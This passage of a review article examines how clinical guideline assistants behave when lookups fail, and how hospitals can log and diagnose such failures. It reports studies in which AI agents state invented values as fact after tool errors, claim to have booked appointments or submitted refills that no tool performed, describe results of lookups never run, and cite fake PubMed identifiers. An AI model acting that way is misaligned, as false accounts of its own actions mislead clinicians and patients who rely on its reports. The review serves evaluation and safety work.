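The tasks explain part of the difference. Sethi and colleagues asked the model for a single value from a single tool. After a timeout it had no other source to use, so honestly reporting the failure was the easy reply. The agents in the other study had several steps to complete and other files and databases to try. An agent that lost one source could piece together a wrong answer from the rest and state it as fact.

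Longer tasks also leave more room for ordinary mistakes. Kaynar and colleagues counted any wrong value stated as fact as a fabrication, even if it came from a slip in a later calculation. Their tables cover only runs with a planned fault, so they do not show how many wrong answers the agents would give when every tool works.

The results also depend on which models are tested. In the payload experiment, DeepSeek-V4 never fabricated after an explicit refusal, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 33% of runs. An average across four agents hides that spread. Gemini 2.5 Flash may simply behave more like DeepSeek when it receives an error, but neither team ran the other's tasks, so the data cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the task.

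The last row of the table reverses the pattern because of where the data broke off. Sethi and colleagues cut the reply before the requested value, so it was visibly missing. Kaynar and colleagues returned some of the rows, which was enough to calculate a believable total. The second case is more dangerous, and a guideline cut off between ceftriaxone and doxycycline resembles it, while one cut off before any dose resembles the first.

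An assistant with a single guideline source is closer to the one Sethi and colleagues studied, so there is reason to expect it to report a timeout honestly. An agent that can also search PubMed, the open web and the hospital's own files is closer to the one in the other study, so its developers should not assume that an error message will prevent a fabricated answer.

### Stronger models

Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026 as agents. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) has the most recent results for such models, and it included three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna). The agents had to count how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. In the faulted runs, the catalogue service mishandled the request, for example by ignoring a condition, and returned a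 wrong but plausible number marked as a success.

Sol reported a wrong count in 89.4% of these runs, Terra in 62.3% and Luna in 59.0%. The average for seven open models was 74.0%. Sol did worst of the three even though it was the most accurate when the service worked, with 98.6% of its counts correct.

These wrong answers differ from an invented dose because the models passed on what the service returned, and nothing in that reply could have revealed the fault. The closest match in the gonorrhoea example is the forgotten index from 2019. A better model would receive the same outdated text, although it might have learned in training that CDC has changed the dose.

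Terra and Luna still gave a wrong count in more than half of runs when the software attached a warning to the suspect result, while Sol's rate fell to 11.3%. Dip and colleagues ran the GPT-5.6 tests on an internal platform at the drug company Genentech and cannot release the logs, so outsiders cannot check the results. None of the faults produced an error message, so the tests don't show how honestly these models would report a timeout.

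### When the model has an answer in memory

All these tests used facts that no model could have learned in training, such as the haemoglobin reading of a fictional patient or the number of records in a made-up catalogue. But when a model fails to look up a guideline, such as CDC's gonorrhoea regimen, it probably has a plausible answer from its training.

That could raise the rate of confident answers above the published figures. It also makes the answers harder to classify. If the guideline server times out and the model replies "500 mg of ceftriaxone plus doxycycline, according to CDC", the scheme of Sethi and colleagues would label the reply a fabrication, because the tool returned no such value. A grader who compared the reply only with the known answer, as Kaynar and colleagues did, would mark it correct. The patient would receive the right treatment, but the assistant would have given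 a false account of where the answer came from, and each method captures only one of these facts.

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a test of health assistants that talk to patients, provides some evidence on invented medical details. Amazon researchers gave ten models the same 1,200 simulated patients. The assistants could use 15 tools to manage appointments, prescriptions, remote consultations and patient profiles. Two strong models scored all 12,000 conversations. Their scores were within one point of clinicians' on a five-point scale in 79% to 93% of cases, depending on the quality they were rating.

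The weakest open models invented clinicians' credentials and pharmacy details, and claimed to have taken clinical actions when no tool had run. Some cited clinical trials with fake PubMed identifiers. None of the 15 tools searched the medical literature, so those identifiers cannot have come from a lookup. Such citations are close to the worst case for a guideline assistant because they look checkable but don't lead to a real source.

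Such inventions were rare in assistants built on Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Capability does not fully explain the difference, because two of the weakest models overall behaved differently from each other. Qwen3-Next-80B often reported that it had booked appointments or submitted refills when it had done neither, while GPT-OSS-120B rarely did so and offered workarounds instead.

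Vatanparvar and colleagues found something like silent ingestion in a medical setting. When the scheduling tool returned the nearest free appointment instead of the one the patient wanted, assistants sometimes confirmed it without checking the time. The results cannot show how often a failed lookup leads to invented details, because the researchers did not break the tools on purpose and give no separate rate for such details.

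An assistant can also report the result of a lookup it never ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined 13 mostly older models with simulated tools, including patient records and a drug-interaction checker. The share of runs in which the agent described a tool's result without running any tool ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model.

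Much of this came from the test software, which let a model write a tool request and a final answer in the same output, then ended the run before the tool could start. The answer therefore contained the model's prediction of the result. The rates are weak evidence of how these models would behave in other software, but a guideline assistant with the same flaw would cite lookups that do not appear in the server's logs.

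### Discarding a correct answer

A failed lookup can also lead a model to withhold an answer it could have given from memory. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared how Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered general-knowledge and science questions with and without tools. When a web search found nothing useful, the model sometimes replied that it had insufficient information, even though it answered the same question correctly from memory when it had no tools.

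The paper illustrates this with individual cases but gives no rate. It reports that direct access to tools lowered the model's accuracy on 198 graduate-level science questions from 44.9% to 39.9%, or by about ten questions. Żywot and colleagues attribute this drop to retrieved material displacing correct knowledge, a related problem that can occur even when a search returns results.

In a clinic, replying "insufficient information" is safer than inventing a dose, but it can still suggest that the evidence is lacking when only the search has failed. Whether an answer from the model's memory would have been useful to the clinician depends on which edition of the guidelines the model would have recalled.

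## How accurate the answers are without the guideline

When the lookup fails and the model answers the gonorrhoea question from memory, it may get the dose wrong or leave out the doxycycline. It may also correctly recall a regimen that CDC has since replaced. The clinician has no retrieved passage to compare with the answer, so even if it is accurate and current, they would have to open the guideline to find that out.

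The clearest evidence on accuracy comes from experiments that asked the same model the same questions with and without the guideline. The researchers left the guideline out rather than making a lookup fail, so their figures measure how accurate the model is when it answers from memory. They don't cover cases in which a failed lookup leads the model to withhold its answer.

### Results from older models

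Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, wrote 85 questions on two German guidelines, one on narrowing of the carotid artery and one on acute stroke. A neuroradiologist and a neurologist graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. Without the guidelines, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered 17 questions correctly (20.0%). When the software gave the model the five guideline passages most similar to each question, it answered 49 correctly (57.6%).

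Wrong answers fell from 28 to 13. However, the most common result without the guideline was an answer the graders called inaccurate (40 answers), meaning incomplete or slightly mistaken but unlikely to cause harm. A comparable answer for the 70 kg man might give the right dose but not mention that people over 150 kg need more.

Larger models from the same period had memorized more. For *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* (Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki, 2025), three neurologists wrote 130 questions on 13 American Academy of Neurology guidelines and asked each question four times. Two raters graded the answers blind, and a third settled disagreements. GPT-4o answered correctly 60% of the time from memory and 87% with the guidelines, while its wrong answers fell from 12% to 4%. The other six models that answered from memory were correct 25% to 44%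 of the time.

The gain for GPT-4o is probably close to the best case, because its document collection held only the 13 guidelines in the test. A hospital's collection would be much larger and harder to search. Even with this small collection, GPT-4o did worse on questions about a hypothetical patient (82% correct) than on knowledge questions (92%), and clinicians often ask about a patient.

In 2024, these models were much less accurate without the guideline. Developers have since replaced all of them, so a hospital could not use these percentages to estimate how much accuracy it would lose today.

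### Newer models

The most recent comparison is *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026). Five general models answered 50 questions on the German guideline for mouth cancer, which has Germany's highest quality grade, S3. They answered each question with and without five passages from the guideline. Claude Sonnet 5, which was not one of the five, scored the accuracy of every answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a reference answer taken from the guideline.

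Claude also marked whether an answer contained what the paper calls content-level hallucination, meaning a claim that contradicts the reference answer or established knowledge, or that makes up specifics. This is broader than fabrication after a failed lookup because it includes facts the assistant recalled incorrectly.

| Model | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with the guideline | Gain | Answers with hallucinated content |
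|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | +0.94 | 36% → 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | +0.86 | 64% → 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | +0.72 | 58% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | +0.36 | 26% → 2% |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.18 | 4.48 | +0.30 | 28% → 4% |
| All five | | | +0.64 | 42% → 4% |

The five models scored almost the same with the guideline, but their scores varied more without it. If a lookup had failed, a hospital using Mistral would have lost about three times as much accuracy as one using GPT-5. The gains from having the guideline were too small to distinguish from chance for DeepSeek and GPT-5. Some of this pattern may come from the scale, because a model that already scores above 4 without the guideline has little room to improve.

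GPT-5, one of the stronger models, averaged 4.18 from memory, which corresponds to "mostly correct with minor errors", but 28% of its answers contained at least one false or invented claim (last column). A model can therefore have a good average score and still give a fair number of answers that contain errors, and a clinician would not know which ones.

Vollmer and colleagues tried 25 further questions on the same guideline, and the stronger models lost more without it than they had on the first 50. DeepSeek gained 1.24 points from retrieval, as much as Mistral, and GPT-5 gained 0.64. The gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were both statistically significant. The first 50 questions are therefore not enough to conclude that a strong model barely needs the guideline.

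An assistant without the guideline may lose more than these gains suggest, because the search did not always find the right text. When the researchers gave the correct section directly to DeepSeek, the only model they tried this with, it scored 4.96 with no hallucinated content.

Claude's scores closely matched those of three surgeons, but both may be biased toward answers that used the guideline. The researchers had planned for the surgeons not to know which answers those were, and removed the citations to hide it. When asked to guess, the surgeons were right 98.5% of the time, so their estimate of the gain from guideline access (+0.61) may reflect an expectation that those answers would be better.

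Answers with the guideline were more accurate even though they were much shorter, averaging 264 words against 484 without it. The gain in accuracy was still 0.48 points after adjustment for length, so a simple preference for long answers does not explain it.

The reported hallucination rates depend heavily on who rated the answers and in which round. In an earlier round, the surgeons reported hallucination in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers from memory, while Claude reported it in 36%. The surgeons also reported it in 7.3% of answers from a version of GPT-5 that had the guideline. In the later round, the surgeons and Claude roughly agreed on the overall rate (16.5% and 18.2%). Vollmer and colleagues consider the earlier figures superseded, but such a large disagreement is a reason to trust the direction of the change more than the exact figure of 42%.

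The questions also probably made answers from memory look less accurate than they would be in a clinic. Seventeen of the 50 were about the strength of a recommendation or its supporting evidence, whereas clinicians presumably ask more often what to do. Every model also had instructions to give recommendation grades where possible, which may have encouraged models without the guideline to invent them. But a hospital's assistant may well have a similar instruction, which would still apply when the lookup failed.

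### Whose guideline the model remembers

A model's answer can also follow a real, current guideline from the wrong country. For *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 cases in which American guidelines on brain and spine imaging conflict with French, British, Canadian or Europe-wide ones. When the question named no guideline, OpenAI's o3, the French model Mistral Large and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 each gave the American answer in 27 of the 30 cases. Asking in French made little difference.

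The researchers then named the guideline the models should follow, testing both the American one and the foreign one for each case. The models answered from memory, then with web search, and finally with the full guideline attached as a PDF. Two neuroradiologists, one still in training, judged the answers. The table gives the share of correct answers, and each figure is based on 30 answers.

| Model | Guideline | From memory | With web search | With the full text |
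|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | American | 76.7% | 90.0% | 100% |
| o3 | Other | 36.7% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Mistral Large | American | 80.0% | 83.3% | 93.3% |
| Mistral Large | Other | 30.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | American | 86.7% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Other | 30.0% | 50.0% | 86.7% |

Across both kinds of guideline, o3 was right 56.7% of the time from memory, 85.0% with web search and 95.0% with the full text. The score from memory is only 6.7 points above the 50% that a model would have got by ignoring the instruction and always giving the correct American answer.

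These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may reproduce foreign guidelines more accurately. The researchers also tested MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model that Google released in January 2026. It followed the American guideline in half the cases and the other guideline in one case out of 30. Its small size may explain much of this, so the result is weak evidence about the large models of late 2026.

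Losing access to the guideline could therefore reduce accuracy far more at a hospital in Lille than at one in Boston. If a French doctor's assistant failed to reach the French guideline on gonorrhoea, the model might well answer with the CDC's regimen, which would be correct by American standards but not necessarily by French ones. Some of the errors that Vach and Vollmer counted when testing against German guidelines may be of this kind, although neither paper checked.

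A general web search, used as a substitute for the guideline, recovered most of the lost accuracy with o3. It helped DeepSeek much less, and on American guidelines DeepSeek scored slightly lower with the search than without it.

### Evidence that access matters less

Several findings, however, seem to show that retrieval does not improve accuracy. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 11 studies, concludes that retrieval made answers more usable but not more accurate.

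The review is weak evidence for or against giving chatbots access to guidelines, because only one of its 11 studies used retrieval. In that study, 20 caregivers rated the usability of two chatbots, and the one with retrieval scored 83.8, compared with 72.5 for the other. The chatbot with retrieval ran on GPT-4 and the other on the weaker ChatGPT-3.5, so the difference in models could explain even this gain in usability. The finding that accuracy did not improve comes from a different study, which tested reworded instructions to ChatGPT-4o without adding retrieval.

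Qwen3-8B scored lower on science questions when Żywot and colleagues gave it tools. This is a better reason for caution, since the model and the questions stayed the same. But the questions were not about guidelines, and the model had to find its material on the open web.

A much larger dispute concerns whether doctors need specialised tools at all. On 12 June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. It compared OpenEvidence and a similar clinical tool, UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, an article on the German technology site heise online, gives the results of its three tests:

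| Test | General models | OpenEvidence | UpToDate Expert AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 exam-style questions (MedQA), share correct | 90.2% to 97.4% | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| 500 tasks scored by physicians' criteria (HealthBench), out of 100 | 77.0 to 88.0 | 62.6 | 61.3 |
| 100 real queries from NYU doctors, rated from 1 to 4 | 3.52 to 3.62 | 3.24 | 3.17 |

Dennstädt does not mention whether the general models could search the web, and neither does *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), a news article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. Without that detail, the study cannot test memory against retrieval. If the general models did answer from memory, their results would be striking evidence that a good model can do without the guideline, but they also differed from the clinical tools in size, training and instructions as well as in access to sources. Dennstädt adds that the researchers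 could not determine why the clinical tools did worse, because their designs are proprietary.

The exam questions are the least informative part for this purpose. Spichak reports that the study's peer reviewers considered it a major limitation that general models had trained on the answers to the public benchmarks. Exam questions also tend to test settled knowledge, which models recall well, and they seldom depend on a recent edition of a guideline.

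The 100 real queries avoid the problem of leaked answers. Three physicians from a panel of twelve rated each answer without knowing which system had written it. Two outside experts told Spichak they found this part the most convincing, though one of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, thought the rating method would favour the more fluent general models. UpToDate Expert AI also declined to answer 19% of the queries, against 1% to 3% for the general models, which presumably lowered its score. The physicians found no statistically significant difference in safety.

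OpenEvidence called on the journal to retract the paper. It alleged that the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and had not disclosed this. Oermann stood by the study and told Spichak that the authors had disclosed their relevant interests.

Later that month, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) obtained the opposite ranking in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They took 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence and had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers in their own specialties. The answers came from OpenEvidence and the general models GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. For accuracy, the physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answer 24.7 percentage points more often than the other model's. Claude and Gemini came out about even overall, while GPT-5.5 was 21.1 points behind. OpenEvidence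 had its largest lead, 38.8 points, on the quality of its sources.

Feng and colleagues are not affiliated with OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the questions and ran the survey. It emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 1.2% completed the evaluation. The questions doctors choose to ask OpenEvidence may also be ones it answers well, just as questions typed into the NYU hospital's version of GPT may suit a general model.

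The general models in this study had web search, so every system could consult outside sources, and the result reflects how well each one found and used them. It suggests that the choice of sources and the engineering around the model still matter with the models of mid-2026, but it gives no estimate of how well those models would do without access to sources. The physicians in both studies also did not check answers against a particular guideline, so they could have approved of an answer based on last year's edition.

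### Advice that has changed since training

A stronger model is more likely to recall CDC's full regimen for gonorrhoea. The current dose dates from 2020, so every recent model could have learned it in training. For the 70 kg man, the best current models may well give the same answer with or without looking up the guideline.

Suppose that CDC changes the dose again next month. A model already in use would still recommend 500 mg, as confidently as a model trained in 2019 would recommend 250 mg, and nothing in its training data would indicate that the dose had changed. Better reasoning would not help, because the new dose would depend on surveillance data and a committee's judgement that the model does not have.

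Something like this has already happened on a small scale. A model whose training ended in the summer of 2025 would still name the right injection for most patients, but its answers could not include the two new oral drugs that the US approved that December. Those drugs would matter for a patient who cannot take the standard ones.

Masanneck and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers from memory tended to get worse on newer guidelines. The model also invented sources much more often for the one guideline published in 2024, which it had probably not seen in training. One incorrect answer relied on a 2010 brain-death protocol that no longer matched the Academy's guidance. By contrast, a Llama-based system with web search did better on the more recent guidelines. The study covered only 13 guidelines, so differences in their difficulty could explain some of these results.

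The comparison by Vollmer and colleagues barely tests how up to date the models are. Their mouth-cancer guideline dates from March 2021, more than four years before testing began, so it could have been in the models' training data. The errors they counted were mostly failures to recall old advice correctly. A guideline revised last month would cause further errors, in GPT-5 as much as in Mistral.

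Looking up a guideline does not keep an answer up to date if the lookup returns an old edition. A strong model's memory would probably be more current than an index that nobody has updated since 2019.

### Answers with no passage behind them

An answer from memory may still include references. Masanneck and colleagues asked every model to list its sources and then looked them up. Working from memory, GPT-4o gave at least one faulty or invented source in 42% of its answers. With the guidelines available, the figure was 14%, and the Llama system with web search gave a faulty or invented source in only one of 520 answers. A single wrong detail, such as an incorrect article identifier, counted against the whole answer, though even that error could keep a clinician from finding the paper.

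Other models name no source or only a vague one. GPT-4 Turbo made general claims such as "according to AAN" in 62% of its answers. In the first round of Vollmer and colleagues' study, the four models without retrieval cited the guideline or its evidence levels in 6% to 25% of answers. A version of GPT-5 with the guideline did so in 89%, usually giving the chapter and recommendation number.

The researchers also used software to check whether the places a model cited appeared in the passages it had received. With retrieval, the rate was between 51% and 89%, depending on the model. When models answered from memory, it was zero by definition, because there were no passages. This measure shows only whether a reader could trace the answers, not whether they were right.

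Repeating a question is a poor substitute for giving the model the guideline passage. When Masanneck and colleagues repeated their questions, GPT-4o's answers from memory received different grades on 33 of the 130 questions, compared with 15 when it had the guidelines. A clinician who asked twice without the guidelines would sometimes get two answers of different quality and have no way to tell which was better.

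Vollmer and colleagues expect retrieval to improve accuracy less as models learn more, and regard the ability to trace advice to a particular edition of a guideline as its lasting benefit. If the lookup fails and the model recommends 500 mg of ceftriaxone for gonorrhoea, the dose may be right, but the clinician still has to find CDC's page to confirm it. That takes a minute. Confirming advice on mouth cancer could take much longer, because the German guideline is 156 pages long.

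## Telling a failed lookup from wrong reasoning

Suppose the assistant recommends 250 mg of ceftriaxone plus azithromycin for the 70 kg man, and the hospital asks an engineer to find out why. The engineer can't tell from the wrong dose alone whether the connection, the index or the model needs repair.

An engineer also cannot tell from a right answer whether the lookup worked, because a model that recalls the current regimen during an outage gives the same answer as one that has just read it.

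| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup reached usable guideline text | The model reads CDC's box and gives 500 mg plus doxycycline | The model reads the box but omits doxycycline, or the search returned only the paragraph on sexual partners |
| Access failed | The call times out and the model recalls 500 mg plus doxycycline | The call times out and the model recalls 250 mg plus azithromycin |

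A wrong answer after a working lookup can be a retrieval miss or a reasoning error, and the table cannot distinguish them. It also has no category for answers that the model gave without attempting a lookup.

A model can answer correctly by luck even when it has almost nothing to guess from. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) asked agents 2,931 questions about real patient records and scored the records they fetched separately from their answers. In one set-up, OpenAI's o4-mini fetched none of the records it needed for questions about medication, yet got 5% of those questions right. Many of the benchmark's questions need only a yes or no. A guideline assistant, which can answer from memory, would probably be right much more often during an outage.

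### What the log must record

To place an answer in the table, the engineer has to know what the model received. The log therefore needs:

- the clinician's question and the exact query the software sent, or a note that it sent none
- the status the guideline source returned, and the status the software passed on to the model
- the full payload as the model received it, with the edition or date of each document
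- the number of attempts and how long each one took
- the model's version, instructions and settings
- the final answer, with any citations
- the correct answer and the passage that supports it

The log needs both the status the server returned and the status the model received, because connecting software can turn a server error into an empty list marked "ok". It also needs the payload as the model received it. If the software cut doxycycline when it shortened the text, a copy saved before that step would still include the drug.

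A clinician has to fill in the last item later, using the guideline edition in force on the day of the question, because no software can do it alone. In *PhysicianBench*, a test of agents that work on patient records, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) logged every model response, tool call and tool reply, and had physicians review what counted as a correct result. That covers most of the list, but few hospitals would accept the work this takes for every question.

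### Running the question again

The engineer can see from the log what went wrong with the lookup, but not whether a better lookup would have changed the answer. To test that, the engineer can rerun the question on the same model, keeping everything else the same, under three conditions: with the original payload, with the correct passage inserted by hand, and with no guideline text.

| Original payload | Correct passage | No payload | What the pattern implies |
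|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The payload lacked something the model needed |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The payload misled the model, or made it withhold an answer it knew |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model cannot use the passage, or the reference answer is faulty |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The inserted passage may be the wrong one or an old edition |
| Right | Right | Either | The original error was unstable, so one run cannot explain it |

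The re-runs do not replace the log. If the payload lacked something, only the log can show whether the source was down or the search picked the wrong paragraph. If the original payload contained the right passage among fifteen others, and the model succeeds when given that passage alone, the original failure was a reasoning error, but a shorter payload might prevent it. Lee and colleagues found that when an agent had fetched every record it needed for a question, it answered more accurately if it had fetched fewer irrelevant ones.

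In the condition with no payload, the engineer should remove the guideline text without adding an error message. A message such as "Tool execution timed out" might make the model decline to answer, and the run would then measure the model's reaction to an error instead of its memory of the guideline.

In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) used part of this method on 1,540 questions about long conversations. GPT-5-mini answered each question with and without stored notes from the conversation, and a judge model compared both answers with the correct one. With the best of nine combinations of storage and search, the notes improved 79.0% of answers and left 6.6% unchanged.

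The researchers also sorted the wrong answers by cause. Depending on the combination, the model lacked sufficient information on 11% to 46% of all questions, and answered wrongly despite having at least one relevant note on 4% to 8%. When they kept the stored text the same and replaced keyword search with a combined search, failures from insufficient information fell from 35.3% to 11.4% of questions, while failures to use the notes changed little, from 5.1% to 6.2%. This is good evidence that the two problems are separate and need separate fixes. But one relevant note may not contain everything the answer requires. If the model had a note that mentioned ceftriaxone but not doxycycline, an answer without doxycycline would count as the model's fault. Yuan and colleagues did not insert the correct note by hand, which would have settled such cases.

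The engineer also has to repeat each run, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. In PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 completed an average of 46.3% of tasks per run but completed only 28.0% in all three runs. If every task had an independent 46.3% chance of success on each run, the model would have completed about 10% in all three. So it completed some tasks reliably and others only some of the time.

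Suppose a model answers correctly half the time when given the original payload. A single re-run would then have an even chance of succeeding, and if it did, the engineer might dismiss the original error as a fluke or credit whatever change they had just made. The chance of five correct answers in a row is about 3%, so five runs per condition make the comparison much more reliable, provided the model runs with the same settings as in the clinic. Settings that reduce variation make the runs easier to compare but may hide how often clinicians see the error.

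### When a wrong answer has more than one cause

If the call times out and the model invents a dose, the hospital needs to fix both the connection and the model's failure to report the timeout. A log that allows only one cause per answer would leave out one of these problems.

In *Failure analysis of RAG in healthcare*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, Apawti (2026) allowed several labels per answer. The system answered questions on the guidelines of the Dutch college of general practitioners (NHG), using five retrieved passages and a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Of 195 questions built around a patient, 61 had a missed retrieval, meaning the passages contained less than 80% of the statements in the correct answer. The answer contained fabricated content in 38 of those 61 cases (62%), compared with 20 of the other 134 (15%).

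Apawti interprets this overlap as a cascade in which missing text leads the model to fill the gap from memory. That is plausible, but the definitions would produce some of the overlap anyway. The thesis labels content as fabricated when the passages support less than 80% of an answer's statements. A dose missing from the passages therefore counts as unsupported even if the model recalls it correctly. A model also assigned all the labels, with little human checking.

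When a failed lookup and wrong reasoning overlap, re-running the model with the correct passage avoids the need to choose a main cause. If the answer becomes right, supplying the passage is enough. If it stays wrong, a better lookup alone would not have fixed it.

### One hundred wrong answers

The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital collects 100 wrong answers from its guideline assistant over a month that included a bad outage. The engineer sorts them by what the log shows, then runs each question five times with the correct passage inserted. An answer counts as repaired if at least four of the five runs are right.

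| What the log shows | Wrong answers | Repaired by the correct passage | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalled access failure | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Unsignalled access failure | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Retrieval miss | 47 | 38 | 9 |
| Correct passage in the payload | 26 | 7 | 19 |
| No lookup attempted | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Total (invented) | 100 | 68 | 32 |

The log lists 21 errors as caused by lost access. Restoring access would have repaired at most 18 of them, since the model got the other three wrong even with the passage. Repairing all 18 would also have required the search to find the right text once the source was back. Better searching could repair up to 38 more errors. Another 19 answers stayed wrong although the payload had contained the passage all along, so no work on the guideline source would fix them.

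The seven repaired answers in the same row need a different fix. The model received the passage each time but used it only when it came by itself, so the engineer might try sending fewer passages.

Suppose that in runs with no payload, the model gives the current regimen from memory in four of the nine unsignalled failures. In those cases the outdated index did more harm than a complete outage would have, because the model gave the old dose from the index instead of the correct one from memory.

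A sample of wrong answers cannot show how often access failed. During the same outage, the model may have answered dozens of questions correctly from memory, and none of those would be among the 100. To measure the failure rate, the hospital has to count failures across all lookups, whether the answer was right or wrong.

### How averages hide outages

Most hospitals that check an assistant at all will look first at its overall accuracy. If f is the share of questions for which access fails, then:

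accuracy = (1 − f) × accuracy with access + f × accuracy without access

In the German study of stroke and carotid guidelines by Vach and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini was right 57.6% of the time with the guidelines and 20.0% without. If access fails for 2% of questions, the overall figure is:

0.98 × 57.6% + 0.02 × 20.0% = 56.85%

The total falls by only about 0.75 points, although the assistant was about a third as accurate as usual for the clinicians affected by the outage. On an 85-question test like the one in that study, 0.75 points is less than one answer. To detect such a small drop reliably, a hospital would need to grade roughly 68,000 answers from before the change and as many from after it.

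An average failure rate of 2% can come from very different problems. The cause could be a timeout on every fiftieth question, or one outage of about 14 hours in a month. In a network of 50 equally busy hospitals, it could be an expired licence at a single hospital, which left clinicians there with no guideline access all month.

The share of errors due to outages is misleading in the same way. With these figures, answers given without access would make up under 4% of all answers that were not fully correct, so an engineer who ranked causes by frequency would put outages near the bottom.

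The formula assumes that clinicians ask similar questions during an outage and that the model always answers. If the model instead reported each failure and gave no dose, overall accuracy would be 56.45%, slightly lower than if it had guessed, so this measure rewards guessing. A hospital can avoid this by separately reporting f, the accuracy with access, and the model's behaviour without access.

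### What published error analyses count

Researchers have sorted the errors of similar systems in several ways. Their percentages look comparable but have different denominators.

| Study | System | Percentages are shares of | Information missing | Information misused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vach and colleagues | Four models with German guidelines | 50 wrong answers | 80% | 16% |
| Apawti | One model with Dutch guidelines | 195 questions about patients | 31% | 14% |
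| Liu and colleagues | 12 agents on patient records | Failed checkpoints | 12.4% | 50.4% |

None of these studies was designed to measure outages. The sources were available, so "information missing" mostly means that the search or the agent did not find the information.

Vach and colleagues' 80% figure comes from the system most like a guideline assistant, and it suggests that improving the search would help most. One author classified the 50 wrong answers by comparing each with the retrieved passages. Typical retrieval errors confused surgery with stenting for a narrowed carotid artery. Others involved tables that the software had made unreadable. These could equally count as unsignalled access failures, because the right page was retrieved in an unusable form. The reasoning errors included misread age limits for an operation to relieve pressure on the brain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no reasoning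 errors, and eight of its nine wrong answers came from retrieval.

Nobody re-ran the questions with the correct passage, so the study doesn't show that supplying it would have fixed 80% of the wrong answers. The classification also excluded 78 answers that graders had marked inaccurate but not wrong. Their mix of causes might have been different, since a model that reads the right passage but omits a detail would tend to produce an inaccurate answer.

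In a separate check that supports the emphasis on search, the researchers had a model write 384 questions, each from one passage, and tested how often search returned that passage in its top five results. The main experiment's search method did so 74.7% of the time. A plain keyword search did so 82.0% of the time, perhaps because guidelines use consistent technical terms, but the difference was not statistically significant.

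In the Delft thesis, missed retrieval affected 31% of questions about a patient and 10% of factual questions. Fabricated content was the most common problem with factual questions, at 14%. Apawti suggests that a patient's symptoms share little vocabulary with a guideline arranged by diagnosis. A test of only factual questions would therefore underestimate missed retrieval in a clinic.

In PhysicianBench, clinical reasoning accounts for half the failures and data retrieval for an eighth, which seems to contradict the German study. But its 100 tasks, taken from real consultations between doctors, are much longer, with 27 tool calls on average. Physicians helped divide the tasks into 670 checkpoints, and each skill's share of the failures depends partly on how many checkpoints tested it. When Liu and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.6, they found few outright wrong conclusions.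 The agents more often left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning.

The agents in PhysicianBench could search the patient's record but had no tool for searching guidelines or the medical literature, so they relied on memory for recommended treatments. Some failures that PhysicianBench counts as clinical reasoning might therefore have happened because the agent lacked the guideline. The only way to find out is to re-run those tasks with the guideline inserted.

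FHIR-AgentBench has no comparable breakdown, but one of its comparisons separates finding data from using them. An agent running on o4-mini fetched 71% of the records it needed and answered 20% of questions correctly. When it could write and run code, it fetched 68% and answered 50% correctly. Retrieval hardly changed, so nearly all of the gain came from handling the records better. In one failure, an agent fetched all the right records but missed the one prescription for famotidine, a stomach drug, because it did not follow the link to the record with the drug's name.

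*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) examined an earlier failure, in which the model never calls the tool. The study gave 19 models 750 tasks that needed a tool, in medicine and four other fields. Each tool returned a value different from the one a model would probably remember, so an answer from memory would be visibly wrong. Eighteen models failed more often by skipping the tool than by calling it and ignoring the result. The exception was the small Llama 3.1 8B, which ignored the result in 30.4% of tasks.

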